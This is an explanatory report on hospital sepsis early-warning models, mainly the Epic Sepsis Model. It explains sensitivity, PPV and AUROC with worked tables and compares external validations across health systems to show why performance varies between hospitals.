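# Sepsis early-warning models: how they perform across hospitals, what clinicians want from them, and why accuracy does not settle whether they are used

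## What is a sepsis early-warning model?

A sepsis early-warning model is hospital software that uses a patient's electronic health record to compute a score for the risk of sepsis, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a set level, so that treatment can start sooner. The most widely deployed example is the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM), which Epic Systems includes in its electronic health record software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were running the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 health care organizations still had the first.

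### The condition

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. The infection may be in the lungs, the urinary tract or a wound, but the damage reaches organs elsewhere in the body. Blood pressure may fall, the kidneys may stop clearing waste, and the patient may become confused.

Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, estimate that there were 48.9 million sepsis cases and 11.0 million deaths worldwide in 2017, with roughly 270,000 deaths a year in the United States. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, by Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), cites a newer and much higher estimate from the Global Burden of Disease study of about 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021. The pandemic may explain part of the increase, but some of it probably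 comes from how the modellers count cases, since sepsis is hard to count for the same reason it is hard to diagnose.

No simple clinical sign, scan or laboratory result uniquely identifies a septic patient, according to the consensus group that wrote the current definition, known as Sepsis-3, in 2016 (quoted in *Sepsis Definitions*, a 2017 article). Early signs such as fever, a fast pulse and quick breathing also occur after surgery or with a bad cold, and the usual signs may never appear in old people or those with weak immune systems. Blood cultures take a day or more to grow, so doctors often have to choose antibiotics before they can confirm the infection.

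The case for early-warning models rests on the premise that earlier treatment (antibiotics, intravenous fluids and removal of the source of infection) saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. According to *The evolution of sepsis care*, a 2026 review, this year's international Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines call for antibiotics within one hour when sepsis is highly probable and within three when it is possible, with more caution when the probability is low. To follow these guidelines, staff must estimate each patient's probability of sepsis early and update it as the patient's condition changes.

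### From the record to the bedside

COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego, began running in two of the university's emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes each step in enough detail to follow one patient through the process. Suppose a 70-year-old man arrives with a cough and a low fever.

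As part of routine care, a nurse records a patient's temperature, pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, and the laboratory later adds a white cell count and kidney tests. Once an hour, a separate program pulls the latest values for every patient in the department, along with their age, sex, existing illnesses and current medication. A neural network uses these data to calculate a score for each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If a patient's data look unlike anything in the records used for training, for example because of a typing error, the program returns "indeterminate" instead of a score. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed that option to reduce false alarms.

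The San Diego team set the alert threshold at the level that would catch 80% of sepsis cases. If the man's score is above it, the system adds the score to his record with the measurements that contributed most, and an alert appears when his nurse next opens the chart. The team sent alerts to nurses because nurses open charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once. The alert stays off for patients who have already begun sepsis treatment or who receive only comfort care.

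The nurse can give three answers: no suspected infection, a sepsis work-up already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately", with a chat window to do so. Each answer stops further alerts about the man for 8 or 12 hours. The doctor may then come to see him and order blood cultures, antibiotics and a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen), or may decide that he has bronchitis and order none of them.

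### Point scores and learned models

Long before they had machine learning, hospitals screened for sepsis with scores that a nurse could add up on paper. The oldest still in wide use is SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome), which dates from 1991. *Diagnosing Sepsis in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, lists its four criteria: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a pulse above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute (or low carbon dioxide in the blood), and an abnormal white cell count. A patient who meets any two screens positive, but a short run raises pulse and breathing rate enough to do that. Yu, Shivakumar and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of early warning scores for sepsis early identification and prediction*, note that nearly half of all inpatients meet at least two criteria at some point in their stay.

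The quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or qSOFA, was introduced with the 2016 definition of sepsis. It gives one point each for confusion, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and 22 or more breaths a minute, and two points count as a warning. It needs no laboratory result, but it misses two-thirds of patients with severe sepsis, according to *Prehospital qSOFA Is Associated with 30-Day Mortality Within Emergency Department Triage Strata*, a 2026 study of ambulance patients. NEWS2, the second National Early Warning Score, combines vital signs, oxygen use and level of consciousness. It is meant to detect deterioration of any kind, but hospitals also use it for sepsis.

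Experts set the rules of a point score in advance. SIRS, for example, adds one point whether the pulse is 91 or 150. A learned model gets its rules from past patients. Developers collect the records of many thousands of hospital stays and label each one by computing whether the patient had sepsis and, if so, when it began. Three computable definitions of sepsis are in common use, and they do not identify the same patients. An algorithm then finds the combination of measurements that best separates the patients labeled as having sepsis from the rest.

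The simplest models use regression, which weights each input and adds the weighted inputs to estimate risk. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it, so the same kidney test result can count differently in an 80-year-old and a 30-year-old. Neural networks can also use changes in a value over time. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attribute the benefit to trends that appear before any single value crosses a threshold. However, nobody can check a neural network's calculation by hand.

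Besides COMPOSER, five learned models matter most here:

- **ESM v1**, which Epic released in 2018 for hospital patients, is a penalized logistic regression (a regression that holds its weights down so as not to overfit), and it counts antibiotics among its inputs.
- **ESM v2**, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees on age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures, scores emergency and ward patients every 15 minutes from 0 to 100, and allows local training, which means refitting its parameters on a hospital's own past patients before use there.
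- **TREWS**, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University, combines patient history with measurements over time in emergency departments and inpatient units; Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, describe a version that waits for a sign of organ dysfunction before it alerts, after which a doctor confirms, dismisses or pauses the alert.
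- **Sepsis Watch**, from Duke University, applies a neural network to demographics, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication for adults in the emergency department, where, as Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, explain, a rapid response nurse reviews the high-risk patients and phones the physician, who decides.
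- **The Sepsis ImmunoScore**, from the Chicago company Prenosis, combines up to 22 measurements, including two blood markers of infection and inflammation, for hospital patients whose doctors already suspect a serious infection.

A doctor has to order the ImmunoScore, much like a blood test, while the other models run in the background on everyone. The doctor gets a result whether the risk is high or low. In April 2024, the ImmunoScore became the first AI diagnostic for sepsis authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In its letter to Prenosis, the FDA (2024) classifies it as a software device "to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis".

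### What the accuracy figures mean

Take 1,000 hospital stays, 30 of them with sepsis, and a model that flags some of them.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 873 | 885 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag, here 873 of 970, or 90%. Ward staff experience the model's performance through its 115 alerts, of which 18 are correct. The share of alerts that are correct, about 16%, is the positive predictive value (PPV). Its inverse is the number needed to evaluate (NNE), the number of alerts that someone must check to find one true case, here about 6.

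These numbers are close to those from real hospitals. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran ESM v2 on 31,951 stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis, at three Boston-area hospitals. At an alert threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a PPV of 14.5%.

A specificity of 90% sounds good and a PPV of 16% sounds dismal, yet both describe the same 1,000 stays. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 32 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them swamps the true cases. Written out, with prevalence as the share of stays with sepsis:

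PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Holding sensitivity at 60% and specificity at 90% and changing only the prevalence gives this:

| Stays with sepsis, per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | PPV | NNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 6% | 17.5 |
| 30 | 18 | 97 | 16% | 6.4 |
| 70 | 42 | 93 | 31% | 3.2 |
| 350 | 210 | 65 | 76% | 1.3 |

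The lower three rows all have real counterparts. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 2.2% and 7.1% of stays involved sepsis. Watson and colleagues, several of whom work for Prenosis, studied ImmunoScore in patients who all had a blood culture order, and 35.2% of those patients had sepsis. A test that doctors order only when they suspect sepsis therefore has a large advantage in PPV over a background alert, even if its algorithm is no better.

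Sensitivity and specificity, which the table holds fixed, can vary between groups of patients. In the Boston data, PPV was 13.7% in patients over 69 and 22.9% in those under 34, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. With equal sensitivity and specificity, the older group would have had a much higher PPV. Its PPV was lower because specificity was only 67.8%, compared with 99.2% in the younger group.

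The threshold matters as much as the prevalence. Lower it, and the model catches more of the 30 while flagging more of the 970. Yu and colleagues computed the paper-and-pencil scores for 45,776 ward patients at a St. Louis hospital, 3.3% of whom developed sepsis, and the results show how far apart two choices can lie. (The NNE column is the inverse of their PPV.)

| Score and threshold | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NNE |
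|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS, 2 or more | 0.74 | 67% | 72% | 7.5% | 13 |
| qSOFA, 2 or more | 0.75 | 33% | 95% | 18.4% | 5 |
| NEWS2, 5 or more | 0.80 | 76% | 71% | 8.1% | 12 |

The comparison somewhat flatters qSOFA, since the researchers used qSOFA itself as part of their definition of sepsis.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. Pairing each of the 30 sepsis patients with each of the 970 others gives 29,100 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is, it is useful for comparing studies but tells you almost nothing about how many false alarms a ward will get. In the St. Louis data, SIRS and qSOFA have almost the same AUROC, but one wrongly flags more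 than five times as many patients as the other.

AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should turn out to have sepsis. Halving every score would change the predicted risks but not the ranking of patients, so the AUROC would stay the same. ESM v2 scores run from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Singla and colleagues reviewed eight real-time models and found that researchers reported calibration seldom and inconsistently.

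All these figures also depend on which patients the model is tested on. A model can fit the quirks of the hospital that supplied its training data, and a test on similar patients from the same hospital will not reveal that. External validation means testing the finished model on patients from hospitals or periods not used to build it. The figures also depend on whether testers count hospital stays or individual scores. The 1,000-stay example judges the model once per stay, but a live model produces a new score every 15 minutes or every hour, and each score can be a false alarm.

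### Accurate, useful, used

It is easy to confuse three questions about these models: whether the score is accurate, whether it is useful, and whether anyone uses it. An analyst can measure accuracy by comparing scores with labels, using old records and without visiting a ward.

A model's usefulness depends on what its alerts change. If doctors had already started antibiotics for 15 of the 18 patients with true alerts, sensitivity would still be 60%, but the model could have sped up treatment for at most three people, while raising 97 false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a needless work-up, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

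Whether a model is used depends on how staff respond to its alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The San Diego nurses closed only about 6% of COMPOSER's alerts without giving an answer. A little over half of their answers were promises to call the doctor, but an answer is only a click and doesn't show that the nurse made the call.

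## What did outside tests of the first widely used model find?

Epic built ESM v1 to replace SIRS as a screening tool. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* reports that the model found more of the right patients with fewer alerts. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic fitted the model, a regression, to 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organizations between 2013 and 2015. An encounter counted as sepsis if it had a billing code for a sepsis diagnosis.

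Every hospital got the same model weights but could choose its own alert threshold. Epic recommended a score between 5 and 8 on a scale that runs to 100.

University of Colorado Health licensed the model in 2017, the year before its general release, and produced an early test with an Epic employee as a coauthor. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) covered 8,206 stays on 15 units at five hospitals and used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the early warning score the hospitals already had. At a threshold of 5, it caught 66% of cases with a PPV of 44%. The researchers called this moderately accurate. The score reached 5 a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, so staff may already have been worried about some of these patients.

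### The Michigan study

Fierce Healthcare reported that by 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals. That year, Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

The researchers used the scores that v1 had computed every 15 minutes for adults admitted to the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 stays. They defined sepsis by combining the public health surveillance criteria with a second rule that required a sepsis code plus two SIRS criteria and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers also left out scores from after a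 clinician had intervened.

The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's documents and earlier reports had put it between 0.76 and 0.83. At a threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and PPV 12%. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of the septic patients, or 67%. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert on each. (The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for the same strategy, but 843 true alerts out of 6,971 works out at eight.)

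The researchers then compared the model with the doctors, using timely antibiotics as the sign that a doctor had recognized the sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed got antibiotics in time anyway. From that figure and the published counts, one can reconstruct roughly what happened to all 2,552:

| Patients with sepsis | Antibiotics in time | Not in time | Total |
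|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Not flagged | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

The 183 patients in the top row are the ones an alert might have helped. The model flagged about one in five of the roughly 867 septic patients who did not get antibiotics in time. These 183 patients were 7% of all septic patients, but news reports often described them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, which made the model sound worse than it was. However, the model flagged 38 hospital stays for each of these 183 patients.

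### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that should come before real use. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, but that attending physicians and ward nurses would need a higher one. It also pointed to the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed", saying the model was meant to find the hard cases.

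The point about the threshold is fair but limited. Michigan's hospitals had adopted a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have lowered sensitivity below 33%, and no threshold could have changed the AUROC. Refitting the weights to Michigan's patients might have raised the AUROC, but v1 did not allow that because its coefficients were static, as Dutta and colleagues note.

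Epic and Michigan differed less on false alerts than it seemed. An Epic report cited in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* gave a positive predictive value (PPV) of 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. Michigan's PPV was 12%, not far from Epic's figure at the lower threshold.

Whether the 183 patients justify the alerts is a matter of judgment. Over the ten and a half months of the study, they averaged about four each week, among some 150 flagged stays. An alert would have helped them only if someone had acted on it, and the researchers could not test that with old records.

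Singh gave two reasons for the gap in AUROC. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes do not reliably identify who had sepsis. Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model built that way learns to predict the cases clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize them, but "we know that clinicians miss sepsis", Singh said in the University of Michigan account. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

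The Michigan researchers also complained that the model's performance documents were confidential and that no outside reviewer had checked them. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy measurements. These claims can both be true, because a hospital that had bought the model could inspect it, while researchers and hospitals still deciding whether to buy it had little information to judge it by.

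### Later tests

The tests that followed did not settle the matter, because they pointed in different directions.

The most favorable result came from a 746-bed urban trauma center. In *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, Cull, Brevetta and Gerac (2023) examined 11,512 stays from 2018 and 2019, 10.2% of them with sepsis according to diagnosis codes. They found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. At a threshold of 5, sensitivity was 86%, specificity 81% and PPV 34%. They had chosen that threshold based on the model's performance at their own hospital, which tends to inflate sensitivity and specificity slightly but does not affect the AUROC. The Ochsner health system ran its own six-month validation before a pilot, excluding intensive care, and also reported in *Alert to Action* that the AUROC among its patients was no worse than in Epic's data.

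At five Wake Forest hospitals in North Carolina, the model seemed to catch most sepsis cases but few of them early. Schertz and colleagues studied 60,507 admissions from June 2019 to the end of 2020, with sepsis defined by the Adult Sepsis Event surveillance criteria and a separate rule for COVID-19. At a threshold of 8, the model caught 85% of cases with a specificity of 73%. But only 20% of the patients who met the surveillance definition had reached a score of 8 by 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. SIRS, the tool v1 was supposed to improve on, had turned positive by then in 43%.

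The weakest results came from two emergency departments in Houston that serve a largely poor population. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits during 2023, using the Sepsis-3 definition and a threshold of 6. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis began within six hours, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. The median lead time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts on septic patients came after sepsis had begun.

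Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that fired at random and found that its specificity was about the same as the model's. This is weak evidence against the model, because any alert that fires on only 5% of visits will not flag most patients without sepsis. The random alert's sensitivity was 1.3%, so v1 did contain information about who had sepsis, even if much of it came too late.

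### Why the results are so far apart

Across all outside tests of v1, Tuttle and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The table sets five of the tests side by side. (The PPV for Schertz and colleagues is a calculation from their published figures at a threshold of 6.)

| Test | How the researchers identified sepsis | Which scores or alerts counted | Stays with sepsis | Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | AUROC |
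|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | Billing codes | Whole stay | 18% | 5 | 66% | 44% | 0.73 |
| Michigan study | Surveillance criteria, or codes with clinical signs | Before clinicians intervened | 7% | 6 | 33% | 12% | 0.63 |
| Cull and colleagues | Diagnosis codes | Not stated in the abstract | 10% | 5 | 86% | 34% | 0.83 |
| Schertz and colleagues | Surveillance criteria, plus a COVID-19 rule | Whole stay | 3% | 6 | 92% | 6% | Not reported |
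| Ostermayer and colleagues | Sepsis-3 | Six hours before onset | 3% | 6 | 15% | 8% | Not reported |
| Ostermayer and colleagues | Sepsis-3 | Whole stay | 4% | 6 | 42% | 31% | Not reported |

The two Houston rows are the most informative because they cover the same patients, alerts and definition of sepsis, and differ only in time horizon. The model alerted on 2,253 patients who had sepsis at some point in their stay, but sepsis began within six hours of the alert in only 550 of them. The other 1,703 alerts count as false alarms under the six-hour rule but as correct over the whole stay, so PPV rises from 8% to 31%.

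A second difference is whether researchers count scores calculated after treatment starts. This matters a great deal for v1 because its inputs include antibiotic orders. Suppose a patient's score is 4 at 2 p.m., when her doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The next calculation includes that order, and at 2:15 her score is 7. A researcher who uses the highest score of the whole stay would record a success for the model, but the Michigan team would have recorded a miss.

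The table probably shows this effect. At the same threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% in Michigan and 92% at Wake Forest, where the researchers counted scores from the whole admission when they measured accuracy. The patients or their records must have differed too, because the model also flagged 38% of the Wake Forest patients who did not have sepsis, compared with 17% in Michigan.

The results may also depend on how each test labeled sepsis. Epic trained v1 on billing codes, and both the Colorado researchers and Cull and colleagues tested it on codes. A patient gets a sepsis code when a doctor has recognized and documented the sepsis, so these tests leave out many of the cases that are hardest to spot. This probably helps explain why the best AUROC comes from one of these tests. But the label is unlikely to explain all of the variation, since the Colorado researchers also used codes and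 had a colleague from Epic, yet found an AUROC of 0.73.

Prevalence accounts for much of the spread in PPV. If sepsis had occurred in 7% of Colorado's stays, as it did in Michigan, instead of 18%, Colorado's PPV would have been about 20% instead of 44%. The setting also matters, because Colorado ran the model on wards and in intensive care, where patients have a day or more of measurements, while Houston ran it on people who had just arrived. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, v1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

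These tests measured different things, so none of them is simply wrong. They often found that the model could pick out patients who would leave hospital with a sepsis diagnosis. The Michigan and Houston tests measured whether the alert came in time to be useful, so their results are more relevant to a hospital that wants to treat people sooner.

### The same model in a pandemic

The number of alerts could change within weeks, even at one hospital. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted v1's alerts at four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

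| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, staff received 43% more alerts from 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That alone would raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the total number of alerts. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

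The researchers did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. Many may have been, because severe COVID-19 can damage organs as other infections do. But hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, so it began with antibiotics, which do not work against viruses.

### What replaced it

Epic released ESM v2 in November 2022, trained on Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Schertz and colleagues describe it as a response to the criticism of v1. In a 2026 test at four health systems, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs for v2 between 0.82 and 0.92. The v1 results therefore no longer apply to the many hospitals that have switched, but others still run v1. The Houston hospitals turned v1 on across their system on December 4, 2022, the month after v2 came out.

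## Why does the same model perform differently from one hospital to the next?

The tests of v1 are hard to compare because each team defined sepsis and counted alerts differently. The 2026 test of ESM v2 by Wong and colleagues removes most of those differences. Researchers at four US health systems applied the Sepsis-3 definition to 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays, excluded every score computed after a patient had met that definition, and compared results at the threshold that caught 60% of cases in each health system. All four had trained the model on their own past patients before switching it on. The remaining differences in performance are large and mostly reflect differences between the hospitals.

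| Health system | Type | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | One tertiary center | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | One tertiary center | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | Six academic and community hospitals | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
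| MetroHealth, Cleveland | One safety-net hospital | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

(A tertiary center takes complicated cases that other hospitals refer to it. A safety-net hospital treats patients whether or not they can pay.)

Anyone setting up the model should look first at the thresholds, because local training evidently does not put every hospital's scores on the same scale. A threshold of 14 at Michigan catches the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, or about 25 at the Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more than 40% of its cases. If MetroHealth used Michigan's, its staff would get more false alerts.

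Which system did best depends on the measure. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts are correct because sepsis is about three times as common there. Oregon also has the longest lead time, largely because its patients became septic later. The median time from arrival to meeting the sepsis definition was 7.2 hours at Oregon and 3.7 hours at Emory, and a patient who becomes septic four hours after arriving can get at most four hours' warning.

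### Version 1 on the same patients

ESM v1 had been running at all four systems and kept computing scores in the background after v2 took over the alerts, so the two versions could be compared directly. At 60% sensitivity, v1's PPV was between 7% and 14%, about half of v2's, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold. Epic's own tests of v2 had found AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, so this time the outside results are in line with the company's figures.

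Two features of the test favor v2. First, Epic trained it to predict Sepsis-3, the definition used in the test, but trained v1 on billing codes. Second, only v2's alerts were live during the test. A nurse who responds to an alert may get a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Sepsis-3 identifies cases partly by those orders, so an alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case. This effect was probably small, because the researchers found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, and staff had already been responding to v1's alerts in the same way.

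The two ranges overlap, however, with v1's AUROC at its best site (0.84) slightly above v2's at its worst (0.82). The site matters about as much as the version, so a hospital would learn less than it might expect from hearing that it has the better model.

### Sicker patients are harder to tell apart

Several things about the four systems differ along with the AUROC.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
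|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Median length of stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The model did worse at the two tertiary centers, where sepsis was more common. Hospitals with a lot of sepsis usually also have many patients who are very ill for other reasons, and these patients are harder to distinguish from septic patients than people with minor injuries are. This can lower the AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median encounter lasted about five hours, so many of the patients without sepsis had probably visited the emergency department and gone home.

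The mix of patients without sepsis can change a model's AUROC even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model ranks a septic patient above a fairly healthy patient 95% of the time, but above a very sick patient without sepsis only 70% of the time. If 90% of a hospital's patients without sepsis are fairly healthy and the rest are very sick, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.925. If half are very sick, it is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825. This difference is about as large as the one between MetroHealth and Michigan.

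Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, had already found a similar pattern for v1. They used more than 800,000 encounters from nine hospitals in one network, between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, later obtained the figures for each hospital:

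| Stays with sepsis | 12.1% | 12.0% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7.2% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

At the two hospitals with the most sepsis, v1 was barely better than chance. Among the others, there is little relationship between the sepsis rate and v1's performance. Its AUROC was 0.70 at the hospital with a rate of 8.2% but 0.60 at the one with a rate of 6.5%. The sepsis rate is only a rough guide to how ill a hospital's patients are.

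The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, according to the University of Michigan. But sepsis is less common at these hospitals, which lowers the models' positive predictive value (PPV), as it did at MetroHealth.

Evidence from other diseases supports the idea that the mix of patients matters more than the disease rate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centers. The models did better at the specialist cancer centers, where 26% of patients had a malignant tumor, than at the other centers, where 10% did. The paper also cites a study of 104 heart disease models, whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so the mix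 of patients explained about a third of the drop.

### Onset in the emergency department or on the ward

A model's performance at a hospital may depend on where patients develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research showing that sepsis that begins in hospital is more complex and harder to predict. Someone who arrives with pneumonia may have a fever, a fast pulse and a high white cell count, unlike most other people in the waiting room. A patient who develops sepsis six days after bowel surgery may have had all three signs since the operation, and may already be taking antibiotics. The study's results fit this explanation, since v2 did better at the two systems where most cases began in the emergency department. But Wong and colleagues did not calculate v2's accuracy separately for emergency, ward and intensive care patients, so the explanation rests on comparing four systems.

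A 2026 study of a single hospital, *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, found that 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent association in all nine departments. Some of this variation may be due to sample size, because an association is less likely to reach significance in a department with few patients. The learned models maintained their performance across departments better than scores with fixed rules did.

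Longer stays may also lower accuracy by giving the model more chances to raise a false alarm. When researchers judge the model once per stay, they check whether any score crossed the threshold, and a patient without sepsis who gets 93 scores has more chances to cross it than one who gets 11. Of these factors, only the number of scores per patient puts the four systems in the same order as their AUROCs. Four systems are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the number of scores cannot be the whole explanation, since Michigan still ranked last when the researchers judged each score separately.

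No analysis of four systems could separate these causes, because the same tertiary centers had more sepsis, later onset and longer stays.

### Missing blood counts

Epic found that v2's scores vary too much in the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet (a routine test that measures white cells, red cells and platelets), and it advises hospitals to ignore those scores. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they had no usable score for patients who met the sepsis definition within an hour of arriving and before a blood count came back, and had to leave them out.

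At Emory these were 10% of all sepsis cases, but at Michigan they were 30%. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw blood, how busy they are and how fast their laboratories work. These differences are unrelated to the algorithm, but they change how many patients it can help.

Excluding cases also changes what 60% sensitivity means. If Michigan's model catches 60% of the 70% of cases that remained in the study, it catches 42% of all its sepsis cases. At the same sensitivity, the figure is 48% for MetroHealth, 51% for Oregon and 54% for Emory. Counting the excluded patients as misses is somewhat harsh, since staff may well see at once that someone who arrives with sepsis is very ill, and an alert could have given them an hour's notice at most. But a hospital needs the lower figure to know what share of its septic patients the model will flag in time.

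### When the inputs reflect local habits

Measurements can also mean different things in different places. Suppose doctors at one hospital order lactate tests only when they are worried, while doctors at another order them for almost everyone. A model trained at the first hospital may learn to treat the presence of a lactate result as a warning sign, and it will then give too many patients at the second hospital a high score. Van Calster and colleagues note that the timing and type of test orders and medication vary between clinicians and regions, and models that learn from electronic records use a lot of this information.

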